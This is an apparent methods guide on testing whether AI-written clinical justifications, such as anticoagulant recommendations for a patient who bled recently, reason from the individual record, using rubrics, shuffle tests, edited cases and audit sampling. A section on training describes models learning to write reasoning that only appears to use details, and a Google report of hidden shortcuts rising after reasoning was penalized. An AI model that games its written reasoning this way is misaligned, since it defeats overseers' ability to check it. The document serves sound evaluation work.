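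Both reasons are about this guest's hot water, so both would do well on a shuffle test, but they contradict each other about the same facts. Past complaints influenced newer models too. In all six Claude and GPT models that Yao and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, serious past complaints lowered the approval rate by 13 to 41 points compared with weak ones. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose close calls, where small influences have the most effect, so clear cases would probably shift less. The result is still a good reason to start a new conversation for every version of a case.

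### Predicting what the model will do next

A justification often implies what the model would do if the facts were different. The bleed-based text for Mr. Brown includes the sentence "If the ulcer were still bleeding, he should wait." An evaluator can change the case this way and check whether the model's recommendation changes to waiting. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. They show an observer the justification, ask the observer to predict the model's answer to an altered case, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than those of an observer who hasn't seen the justification.

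The results so far conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations by leading models helped predict their behavior in seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit from explanations by two Qwen models. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. The second paper studied odd behavior and mistakes in open-ended conversations, which are probably harder to explain than ordinary answers. Neither result is specific to medicine.

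The evaluator can also ask the model which fact would change its answer. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic edit that would make a different option correct, and then to answer the edited question. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded, though MedGemma 27B succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts. The researchers used the first other option as the target, and for some questions no small edit could make that option correct. An automated judge decided which edits were plausible, and no clinician checked its decisions.

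A justification can help an observer predict a model's recommendations without being specific to the case. For example, an observer could correctly predict from the score-only text that the model will recommend an anticoagulant even for a man who is still bleeding.

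## Can graders tell using a detail from mentioning it?

A grader needs only one case, whereas predicting a model's answers requires a set of altered cases. The grader reads the justification alongside the record and scores it. A good grader should notice that the passing-mention text for Mr. Brown includes his bleed but doesn't use it in the reasoning. However, the usual grading forms have no item for this, and specialists have given full marks to reasoning that lists some facts without using them.

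### What the standard forms ask

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) is a common form for rating clinical notes. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* lists its nine items: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and consistent. Raters score each item from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45.

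*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduces the PDSQI-9, a version for summaries that models write from several notes. It leaves out "up to date" and "consistent" because other items cover them, and adds items on citing the source notes and avoiding stigmatizing language.

Neither form has an item for whether the text would suit a different patient. "Synthesized" comes closest, since a high score means that the text reflects an understanding of the patient's status and an ability to develop a plan of care. "Thorough" measures whether the note covers every issue that matters to the patient, and "useful" measures whether it is extremely relevant. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* left out "useful" as too ambiguous to score. The PDSQI-9's developers connect specificity with "succinct",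 but that item rewards brevity.

The score-only text for Mr. Brown could do quite well on the PDQI-9. Suppose a rater gives it 5 for being accurate, organized, comprehensible, succinct and consistent. Because it leaves out the bleed, the rater gives it 2 on the other four items. The total is 33 out of 45, an average of 3.7 for a justification that ignores the most important fact about him. The passing-mention text would probably gain a few points for thoroughness, although its argument is the same. (These scores are invented.)

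*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* points out that the PDQI-9 was not meant to check for specific components of a note. This makes it easy to use in any specialty, but it also means the form has no instruction to look for a recent bleed.

### Do raters agree?

To test the PDSQI-9, seven physicians made 779 evaluations of summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models. Some prompts told the models to make mistakes so that quality would vary. Reading the notes and rating one summary took a junior physician about 11 minutes.

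The developers report two overall measures of agreement, an intraclass correlation of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. The first describes the average score of several raters, and the second describes how far individual raters agree beyond chance. A standard formula shows how averaging improves reliability:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.57, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.87, so the two figures are consistent. An evaluator who has only one grader per justification should expect a reliability of around 0.57.

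Physicians agreed well on whether a summary cited its sources (an alpha of 0.765) and whether it was succinct (0.663). They agreed much less on whether it was "useful" (0.348) or "synthesized" (0.308), the item closest to case-specific reasoning. Only "comprehensible" did worse, at 0.146, probably because nearly all the summaries were easy to read and so differed little on this item. The physicians also had to judge whether the notes gave the model any opportunity to synthesize information, and they were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

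In some studies of AI-written notes, raw agreement between graders overstates their reliability. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators were within one point of each other at least 96% of the time on every item, but the intraclass correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* reports that pairs of raters gave the same score 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19.

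This happens when most scores are near the top of the scale. If two raters each give a 5 to a random 80% of notes and a 4 to the rest, they will match 68% of the time and never differ by more than a point, even though their scores contain no information about the notes.

### Eighteen appointments in Australia

Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) ran an AI scribe silently in five clinics before an outpatient trial on Australia's Gold Coast. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, they used a version of the PDQI-9 to compare its notes with those the clinicians had written for the same 18 appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6.

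| Average score out of 5 | Clinicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Organized | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Succinct | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| Synthesized | 4.28 | 4.50 |
| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |

One senior clinician from the project team did all the rating, so these results are only suggestive. The accuracy gap totals three points across the 18 pairs. The AI notes' biggest advantages were in organization and thoroughness, which a note can have without much reasoning about the patient.

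The rater checked both notes against a transcript of the appointment. Clinicians in the trial said they also rely on the patient's earlier records and details they don't say aloud. A note can match the transcript well and still lack the facts that make a patient unusual.

In one example from the trial, the AI draft was about the right patient, but a clinician supplied most of the reasoning. The patient was waiting for bowel surgery after an infection with the bacterium C. difficile. The draft said to repeat a stool test before the operation and to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The clinician kept both instructions but explained that the test was needed partly because the symptoms were ambiguous and the patient was anxious. The clinician also wrote that the patient should stay on a preventive antibiotic until surgery, and described when preventive treatment for C. difficile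 would be unnecessary.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, found similar changes in 200 notes from a California health system. Of 713 edited passages, 25.9% involved a diagnosis, as when a clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Clinicians also deleted symptoms that nothing in the visit supported, so the drafts could be falsely specific as well as too general.

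### Scoring specificity directly

Some rubrics have an item for specificity. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had four models classify pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects from a few labeled examples and explain their choices. Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities.

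The specificity score depends on how many of the stated features are precise, concrete and non-generic:

| Score | Share of features that are specific |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1–33% |
| 3 | 34–66% |
| 4 | 67–99% |
| 5 | 100% |

A separate score, local discriminativeness, is calculated with the same steps but measures the share of features that set the chosen class apart from the other candidates. Suppose a model has to choose between two flowers that both have five yellow petals. "Five yellow petals" describes either flower precisely but gives no reason to choose one over the other. Mr. Brown's old job as a bus driver is also a specific detail that doesn't help to choose between the possible answers.

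Discriminativeness correlated with correct classification at 0.30 to 0.35 in three of the four explanation formats, and at 0.21 in the fourth, which required formal logic. The correlations for specificity were only about 0.13 to 0.18.

The format of the explanation also affected the specificity score. When the models had to list features with their values and write if-then rules, average specificity was 4.14, compared with 3.73 for ordinary prose. Discriminativeness also went up, so the extra detail was not all padding. But asking for more detail didn't lead to better decisions, as accuracy was slightly lower with the lists, at about 92.3% compared with 93.6%.

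Three researchers checked the grader by scoring 192 of the explanations themselves, with two of them scoring each one. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.607 for specificity and 0.656 for discriminativeness, but at only 0.376 for whether an explanation was free of invented features. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to most explanations scoring close to 5, which left few differences to rank. They may be right, but the grader's ability to catch invented features remains largely unproven.

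### Grading against an expert's reasons

Graders who can compare a text with an expert's reasoning don't have to rely on how specific it sounds. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions for which experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. One model grades another model's reasoning by checking how many of the expert's steps it contains.

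These grades correlated with human experts' grades at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model being tested. When the grader didn't have the experts' reasoning, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.27. The grader also graded far too high without it, giving all twelve models averages between 0.82 and 0.91, while the human experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

A grader without a reference probably responds largely to how plausible the writing is. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* used three models to grade notes, without a reference for most items, and gives the same warning about its scores.

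A reference doesn't solve the whole problem. In one MedThink-Bench question, a man who has been in the hospital for a week after a stroke develops pneumonia, and the model has to pick the most likely microbe. The experts' reasoning has three steps:

- The fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection.
- The infection began a week after admission, so he probably caught it in the hospital.
- The most common cause of early hospital-acquired pneumonia in patients who are not on a ventilator is Staphylococcus aureus.

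Llama-3.3-70B noted the hospital setting and wrote that the cause should be a microbe typical of hospital-acquired pneumonia. It then chose Streptococcus pneumoniae, a leading cause of pneumonia outside hospitals, reasoning that it can also cause the hospital kind. The model scored two out of three. Partial credit is reasonable, but part of it was for recognizing the hospital setting, which made no visible difference to the answer.

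References can also contain mistakes. The model called the man's white cell count of 8,900 slightly elevated, but it is normal. The experts' reasoning also cites this count as a sign of infection, so a grader who relied on that reasoning would have no grounds to object.

Scores also depend on the grader. Larger models gave Llama's reasoning average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave it averages between 0.70 and 0.89.

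### What the rubrics leave out

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reviewed these and other instruments in October 2026 and found none that covers clinical reasoning as a whole. Existing rubrics are fairly good at judging how a text summarizes the patient's problem and justifies a diagnosis, but they are weakest at judging faithfulness.

The review also found no test of whether a model recognizes that a later record replaces an earlier one. If Mr. Brown's chart contains an old note saying his ulcer is bleeding, a justification could quote it exactly and still be badly out of date.

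A wrong answer can also earn credit on a rubric for covering the right points. The review describes a study by Ruan and colleagues of long expert-level answers in nine fields. On average, models covered over two-thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but the best model's overall F1 score was 33.4. Coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

### Diagnosis and reasoning scores in South Africa

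*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much stronger evidence of case-specific reasoning. Ten models used clinical notes, test results and scans to diagnose 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists had already agreed on a diagnosis for each patient and written down their reasoning. A jury of three models then scored each model's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5.

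Across 3,033 pairs of cases and models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues conclude that this is inconsistent with generic reasoning and rules out superficial pattern-matching. (The response counts in their main results add up to only 2,734, so the larger figure may include other runs.)

The correlation supports a narrower conclusion, that the jury usually found a model's reasoning close to the specialists' when the model reached their diagnosis, and usually marked down both the diagnosis and the reasoning when it didn't. The jury rarely considered the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis terrible.

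Generic reasoning could produce the same pattern. Imagine a model that stores one textbook paragraph for each disease and prints the paragraph for whichever disease it picks. For 60 of 100 patients it picks correctly, and the jury gives 5 for the diagnosis and 4 for the reasoning. For the other 40 it picks wrongly, so the paragraph argues for the wrong disease and the jury gives 2 and 1. The correlation between the scores is a perfect 1, even though every stroke patient gets the same text. (The numbers are invented.)

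The scoring rule makes a high correlation likely. Bassett and colleagues score reasoning by how closely the model's causal story and key evidence match the specialists' reasoning, and an argument for the wrong disease can hardly match it.

It is also unclear what information the jury had. According to the methods section, the jury had no access to case data or to the specialists' reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. If the jury had only the specialists' diagnosis, it could do little more than check whether the reasoning led to it. Without the record, it couldn't tell whether a test result in the reasoning was real.

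A better test of their claim would include only patients with the same correct diagnosis. If the reasoning for one stroke patient scored as well against the specialists' reasoning for another, it would be specific to strokes but not to the patient.

The jury's reasoning scores correlated at 0.66 with the specialists' own scores for the same outputs. A second panel of specialists, who rescored 30 outputs without seeing the cases, reached only 0.31. The models were probably no worse at this task than people, partly because people are not very consistent at it.

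### Details that do no work

In one published example, specialists gave full marks for mentioning details. The patient had a stroke that caused weakness on the right side and trouble speaking. The specialists reasoned that greater weakness in the arm than in the leg pointed to the left middle cerebral artery, and that the speech problem suggested damage to the cortex. A CT scan showed no bleeding, so they concluded that a blocked artery was most likely.

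The specialists gave the model's reasoning 5 out of 5. It listed sudden weakness and speech trouble as hallmarks of a stroke and included the point that a CT scan "would help rule out" bleeding, but left out what the scan showed and which artery was involved. Metabolic acidosis and a raised troponin level were "also noted", with no explanation of what either meant for the diagnosis.

The graders gave the same score to the reasoning in a hepatitis case, where the model used a positive antibody test and a very high viral load as evidence for an acute hepatitis B infection. A reader who saw only the scores would think the reasoning was equally good in both cases.

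A justification can therefore collect precise details in at least two ways without reasoning well from the patient's record. It can list true facts that the argument doesn't need, like the overdocumentation that worries auditors, or it can make facts up. Here is one of each for Mr. Brown:

- Listed: "This 76-year-old retired bus driver lives with his daughter. He bled from a stomach ulcer three weeks ago while taking rivaroxaban, and his doctors sealed it. His score of 4 is above the threshold for treatment. The benefit of preventing a stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding, so he should take an anticoagulant."
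- Invented: "He bled from a stomach ulcer three weeks ago, but a second endoscopy on Monday showed that it has healed completely. A stroke is now the greater danger, so he should restart."

Mr. Brown has not had a second endoscopy. The invented text is the more dangerous of the two because its false detail supports its conclusion. A grader who checks only whether the argument uses its details would accept it, so someone also has to check the details against the record.

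AI-written clinical notes can contain invented details that make them sound specific. In the Gold Coast trial, 47% of the 43 staff who answered the survey had seen the AI scribe make details up or get them wrong, including drug allergies, blood pressure readings and living arrangements. Memon and colleagues also report that the scribe sometimes leaned toward particular diagnoses and their typical features. Generic reasoning could lead to false details about a patient in this way.

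These studies give only indirect evidence on whether graders reward length or detail, because they compare different texts instead of adding detail to the same one. The specialists' perfect score for the stroke reasoning and the higher specificity scores for lists suggest that graders give some credit for mentioning a detail. But the Gold Coast rater also found the AI notes more succinct, so a preference for long notes doesn't explain their lead.

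An evaluator can test a grader by adding five true but irrelevant facts to each of a few justifications, then having the grader score the original and longer versions without labels. If the longer versions get higher specificity scores, the grader is rewarding details that the justification mentions but doesn't use.

### Listing the required particulars in advance

A better approach is to decide before grading which facts an adequate justification for the case must address. These facts are the required particulars. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends something similar, with required, optional and prohibited items for each case, weighted by clinical importance.

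For each required particular, the grader answers three questions:

- Does the justification include it?
- Does the record support what the justification says about it?
- What does it change in the argument?

The third question separates using a fact from mentioning it. A fact might change the recommendation itself, the choice of drug, the timing or what the doctor should watch for. If the grader can delete the fact and the argument still reads as complete, the justification has only mentioned it.

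| Required particular for Mr. Brown | Score-only | Passing-mention | Bleed-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| His stroke score is 4 | used | used | used |
| He bled three weeks ago | missing | mentioned | used, as a reason for caution |
| The ulcer is sealed and he has not bled since | missing | missing | used, as the reason he can restart |
| He was taking rivaroxaban when he bled | missing | missing | partly used |

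The evaluator can then calculate two rates:

mention rate = required particulars included correctly ÷ all required particulars

use rate = required particulars that change the argument ÷ all required particulars

The passing-mention text has a mention rate of 50%, twice that of the score-only text, but both have a use rate of 25%. The bleed-based text uses at least three of the four facts. It gets only partial credit for the last one because it recommends apixaban instead of rivaroxaban without explaining why. Without the list, a reader could easily miss this gap because the text reads well.

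The list for Mr. Adams would be shorter, with only his stroke score and the fact that he has never bled. The score-only text leaves out his bleeding history but would otherwise be adequate. Graders can therefore accept a standard justification when the patient has no unusual features.

Simple averages can hide the worst omissions. The October review describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. If Mr. Brown's list had ten items of equal weight, a justification could omit the bleed and still score 90%. The review therefore recommends capping the total score when a safety-critical item is missing.

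Yes-or-no questions should also make grading more consistent. In one study that the review cites, replacing broad ratings with such questions raised average agreement among twelve model graders by 0.45. This figure measures raw agreement. In a separate audit of 21 model graders, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. The improvement is probably real, but evaluators should report the corrected figure.

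The method still depends on a good list. Experts may disagree about what belongs on it, as the PDSQI-9 raters disagreed about whether there was anything to synthesize. A model may also find a sound reason that nobody listed, so the grader needs a way to credit it. The evaluator shouldn't show the model the list, because the model could then just work through it.

Judging whether a model used a detail is harder than spotting a mention of it. Suppose a model writes, "Because he bled three weeks ago, his doctors should weigh the risks carefully. On balance, he should take an anticoagulant." The word "because" makes the bleed seem to affect the recommendation. To check, the grader has to consider what the text would recommend if the bleed were left out, and here it would still recommend an anticoagulant.

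Deleting facts one at a time can mislead here too, as it did with the redacted exam questions. The bleed-based text mentions that doctors have sealed the ulcer and that Mr. Brown has not bled since. Either fact alone might be enough to support restarting, so the grader should delete both together before deciding that the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

Even a perfect use rate describes only the written argument, not how the model chose the drug.

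### Training a model on the score

Training a model to maximize a specificity score that counts details will probably teach it to include more of them, even if they are irrelevant or false. If the score instead measures whether the argument uses the details, the model will learn to write arguments that appear to use them, though it may not use them to reach its decision.

The second outcome could make the model harder to check. When a model decides from the stroke score and writes the score-only text, the reader can at least see how shallow its reasoning is. After training, it might still decide from the score but write the bleed-based text. The recommendation would be no safer for a patient who was still bleeding, and the reader could no longer tell from the text that the reasoning was shallow.

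*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a similar case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

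In both Google's accident and training on a specificity score, the training signal depends on the text, and changing the text can be easier for the model than changing how it decides. But Google's accident involved a penalty for admitting to something, while a specificity score would reward a model for writing something. Google's result also came from a single training run, so nobody should expect the same percentages elsewhere.

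Training doesn't always go wrong in this way, and some models have learned to give more specific feedback on papers. But the two Qwen models trained to explain themselves better gave explanations that were specific, confident and often wrong. It is safer to reward correct decisions on pairs of cases that differ in one important fact, because a model can't earn that reward just by writing a better paragraph. A developer who does reward specific writing should keep some required particulars and edited cases out of training, and use them to check whether the decisions have improved along with the text.

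## How can an evaluator combine these tests in one audit?

An evaluator can run quick tests on many justifications and keep the slower ones for a few, because no single test for generic reasoning is both quick and reliable. A similarity score takes seconds to compute but misses reworded arguments, and doctors need hours to prepare the edited cases that are more informative.

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*. Their system, Cedar, predicts outcomes for children with diabetes and lists the values in the record behind each prediction. A program compared all 70,246 of these values with the records and found four mismatches. The researchers then hid some of the values in 110 records to see whether the predictions changed, and two specialists read 63 cases.

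The accurate citations are weaker evidence of case-specific reasoning than they seem. A review of Cedar's errors in type 2 diabetes found that it mostly predicted that a child's latest result would continue, about as often when the result later changed as when it didn't. A rule like that can be applied to nearly every child and still be accompanied by perfect citations. None of the tests compared one child's rationale with another's.

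Suppose an insurer used a model to make 12,000 decisions last year about whether to pay for starting or restarting an anticoagulant, with a written justification for each. An evaluator has time to examine 200 of them. (The insurer and all the figures from its audit are invented.)

### Drawing the sample

The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of autism payments in Wisconsin is a good model for this step. OIG began with a sampling frame, a list of every item it could select, which contained 36,345 enrollee-months worth $121.2 million. The frame left out months with less than $500 in federal money and providers already under OIG investigation, so the estimates don't cover them.

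The sampling unit was the enrollee-month, so OIG took all of a child's claims for a month or none. The 100 sampled months contained 3,553 claim lines. Treating each line as an independent result would have made the findings look far too precise, because a therapist who writes one poor note will probably write others.

OIG split the frame by payment size and used random numbers to draw 50 months from each part. The part with larger payments had under a third of the months but just over half of the federal money, so each of its months had a better chance of selection. To get from the sample to the whole state, OIG's software had to undo this imbalance:

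estimated total = N₁ × m₁ + N₂ × m₂

Here N is the number of months in each part of the frame, and m is the average improper payment per sampled month in that part. The estimate is 24,814 × $418.94 + 11,531 × $994.44, or about $21.9 million.

OIG instead based its refund request on $18.5 million, the lower end of a 90% confidence interval that runs to $25.2 million. The lower end should fall below the true total 95% of the time, and it is the "at least $18.5 million" in the audit's title. The $94.3 million of potentially improper payments is a middle estimate, so it is less cautious.

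In the HHS OIG podcast *Statistical Sampling in OIG Reviews*, the agency's statistician Jared Smith explains that a low estimate gives the provider the benefit of the doubt. He also says that OIG keeps all the data needed to reproduce a sample and applies an estimate only to the group the sample came from.

The evaluator samples from a list of 12,000 decisions, one per patient. Only 2,400 of the patients have ever had a serious bleed, so a simple random sample of 200 would include about 40 of them. That is too few to learn much about the cases where generic reasoning is most dangerous, so the evaluator draws 100 patients who have had a serious bleed and 100 who haven't.

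### What a sample of 100 can show

Suppose that 12 of the 100 justifications for patients who have bled never mention the bleed. The rate among all 2,400 such patients is probably not exactly 12%, and the Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

interval = [x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

Here x is the number of failures, n is the size of the sample, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 failures in 100, the interval is 7.0% to 19.8%.

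The simpler formula that textbooks often give works badly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If there are no failures, the formula gives an interval with no width, as if the rate were certainly zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) also found the Wilson interval more accurate. It warns that several texts by or about one person need a further adjustment. The evaluator avoids this by taking one decision per patient.

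The cautious end of the interval depends on the claim. At OIG's 90% confidence level, the interval runs from 7.6% to 18.4%, or 183 to 441 of the 2,400 patients. If the evaluator wants the insurer to pay for reviewing past decisions, "at least 183" is the fair figure. "Possibly as many as 441" is more useful for deciding whether the model is safe to keep using.

The two groups also need different weights in any overall rate. Suppose two of the 100 justifications for patients who have never bled also omit a decisive fact, such as kidney failure. Fourteen of the 200 justifications are then faulty, but the overall rate is not 7%:

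(9,600 × 2% + 2,400 × 12%) ÷ 12,000 = 4%

### When a test finds no failures

None of the 100 justifications for patients who have never bled invents a bleed. That doesn't mean the model never does this. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no events, at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Justifications checked, with no failures | Upper limit |
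|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For 100 justifications the limit is 3.0%, so there could still be about 280 invented bleeds among the 9,600 patients. The 13.9% and 5.4% limits come from tests of an AI evaluation method in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026). The paper cautions that such results don't mean the method has no false positives, or that it will work on kinds of cases outside the sample.

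The limit also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the evaluator's program detects only 80% of invented bleeds, the upper limit rises from 3.0% to 3.7%.

An audit of this size cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean results to have less than a 5% chance of missing a harm that occurs 1% of the time. The number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time requires about 3,000.

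### Listing the facts and setting thresholds

First, two doctors use the records to list the required particulars for all 200 patients and mark the decisive facts. This takes more of their time than a similarity score, but it has to happen before they read the justifications, because they may otherwise list the facts that a persuasive justification includes. A program then searches each justification for these facts, and a doctor checks the apparent omissions in case the model wrote "hemorrhage" instead of "bleed". The evaluator finds the 12 missing bleeds this way.

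Next, the same two doctors each write their own justifications for 40 of the patients, 20 who have bled and 20 who haven't, using the same instructions and word limit as the model. The evaluator uses their texts to estimate how much similarity to expect from careful writers, and sets the threshold accordingly.

For each text, the evaluator masks names and numbers, then computes its average similarity to the same author's other texts about the same group of patients. The average is fairer than the similarity to the closest match, because the model has written 100 texts per group and each doctor only 20. The closest match tends to be more similar when there are more texts to choose from.

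Among the first doctor's texts about patients who have bled, the highest average is 0.50, so the evaluator flags any model text above that. The same method gives a threshold of 0.86 for patients who have never bled, because there is much less to say about them. A single threshold of 0.50 would have flagged nearly every justification in that group.

The second doctor's texts can test the threshold because they weren't used to set it. Two of the 20 about patients who have bled exceed 0.50, a false alarm rate of 10%. With so few texts, the confidence interval is 3% to 30%, so the evaluator should treat a flag as a reason to look further, not as a finding.

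### Screening and matching

The screen flags seven of the model's 100 texts about patients who have never bled, close to the second doctor's rate. It flags 31 of the 100 about patients who have bled, so the evaluator spends the rest of the budget on that group, where repetition is harder to excuse and a missed fact is more dangerous.

Before relying on the screen, the evaluator tests it on texts known to be generic. Another model rewords the score-only argument in 20 ways, and the evaluator mixes the results with the real justifications. The screen flags six of the 20, or 30%. Since it also flags 10% of the second doctor's texts, it barely separates generic reasoning from good reasoning. Kaur makes the general point that a test's value depends on the difference between these two rates, not on how often it flags a text.

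The shuffle test is slower but does much better. For each of the 100 patients who have bled, the evaluator searches the insurer's records for three near matches, meaning people with the same illnesses and stroke score whose bleeding differed in its source, its date or whether it has stopped. A doctor who doesn't know which record is the right one rates how well each justification fits each of the four records, which takes 400 ratings in total.

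A justification passes if it fits its own patient better than it fits any of the other three. Nineteen of the 20 planted texts fail, compared with two of the second doctor's 20. This gap is 85 percentage points, up from 20 with the screen.

The model passes for 61 of its 100 patients. The 12 justifications that omit the bleed do not pass. The second doctor's pass rate was 90%, but on only 20 texts, with an interval of 70% to 97%. The model's interval is 51% to 70%, so it very likely does worse than the doctor, though how much worse is unclear.

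### Changing two facts

The evaluator picks 40 of the 100 patients at random and makes two edited copies of each record. One copy changes a decisive fact, usually whether the bleeding has stopped. The other changes something irrelevant, such as a former job. The evaluator also has the model decide each unedited case a second time, to measure how much its decisions vary when the record stays the same.

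A doctor has to check the edits. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) reports a human audit of changes a model made to written rationales. Of 48 changes meant to introduce an error, 42 were valid, but only 36 of 50 paraphrases meant to be harmless were strictly so. Paraphrases may therefore need at least as much checking as edits meant to introduce errors.

Invalid edits can make a model look worse than it is. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. When a system rejected someone, the researchers changed the facts it had given as reasons and ran it again. Five systems built only on language models reversed their decisions in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. If every invalid edit left the decision unchanged, the best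 system would have reversed about 81% of its decisions on valid edits (65 ÷ 80). Invalid edits could therefore explain some of its failures, but probably not all.

In the insurer's audit, a doctor decides each edited case before seeing the model's answer. For four of the 40 decisive edits, the doctor either finds a contradiction in the record or thinks the original decision still stands. The evaluator drops these and counts the other 36.

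| After the decisive edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reasons and decision both changed correctly | 20 |
| Reasons mentioned the new fact, decision stayed the same | 9 |
| Neither changed | 6 |
| Decision changed, reasons did not | 1 |

The model responded fully in 20 of 36 cases (56%, interval 40% to 70%). Two of its 40 decisions changed after the irrelevant edits, and two also changed in a rerun of the unedited cases, so there is no sign that the irrelevant facts influenced it.

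### Reading the disagreements

Reading a justification closely against the full record takes the most work, so the doctors don't do it for all 100. They already know that 12 omit the bleed, and the screen and the shuffle test sort the other 88 into four groups. The doctors read every justification on which the two tests disagree, and a random third of the rest, to decide whether the argument uses the bleed or only mentions it.

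| Wording and fit | Texts | Read | Bleed not used | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording, poor fit | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Similar wording, good fit | 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Varied wording, poor fit | 18 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Varied wording, good fit | 48 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 50 | 19 | 27 |

Adding the 12 omissions to the estimated 27 gives 39 justifications out of 100 that don't use the bleed. The interval would be 30% to 49% if the doctors had read all of them, but it is a little wider because they read only a third of the texts on which the tests agreed.

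The audit needs the random third because the disagreements alone would overstate the rate. Of the 31 disagreements, 15 texts (48%) don't use the bleed, compared with an estimated 31% of all 88. Palacios and colleagues chose their 63 cases to cover both right and wrong predictions, so they don't treat the results as an estimate of Cedar's accuracy.

Their study is also why the doctors get the full record. The specialists who reviewed Cedar saw only its citations and reasoning, and they reached the same prediction as Cedar in about nine of ten cases. In 29 of the 31 cases that Cedar got wrong, at least one specialist made the same mistake. A reader who sees only the facts a model selected can easily reach the same wrong answer.

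### What different patterns suggest

Forty of the patients have results from all three tests of the model's text, except where the doctor rejected an edit. An evaluator can usually learn more from the combined results than from any one result.

| Wording across cases | Fit against near matches | After a decisive edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Good | Reasons and decision change | A harmless template |
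| Similar | Poor | Neither changes | Generic reasoning in stock wording |
| Varied | Poor | Neither changes | Generic reasoning, paraphrased |
| Varied | Good | Reasons mention the new fact, decision stays | Details that the argument doesn't use |
| Either | Poor | Decision changes, reasons don't | A fact that affects the decision but is missing from the justification |
| Either | Either | Irrelevant edits also change the decision | Unstable decisions, if repeat runs vary as much |

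Suppose the wording varied in four of the six cases in which neither the reasons nor the decision changed. A search for repeated text would have missed all four, although the model was giving different patients the same argument in new words. But 12 of the 13 justifications with similar wording and a good fit used the bleed, so an evaluator who penalized repetition would have marked down some of the model's better work.

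These explanations are only starting points. A justification could fit poorly because the near matches were too similar, in which case the doctors' own texts would also do badly on the same patients. A template could handle a change in bleeding but miss a change in kidney function, which the edits didn't test.

### Reporting the results

The table of four groups is more useful than a single specificity score averaged across the tests. The table separates a harmless template, which fails the similarity screen but passes the shuffle test, from a paraphrased generic argument, which passes the similarity screen but fails the shuffle test. An average would give both the same middling score.

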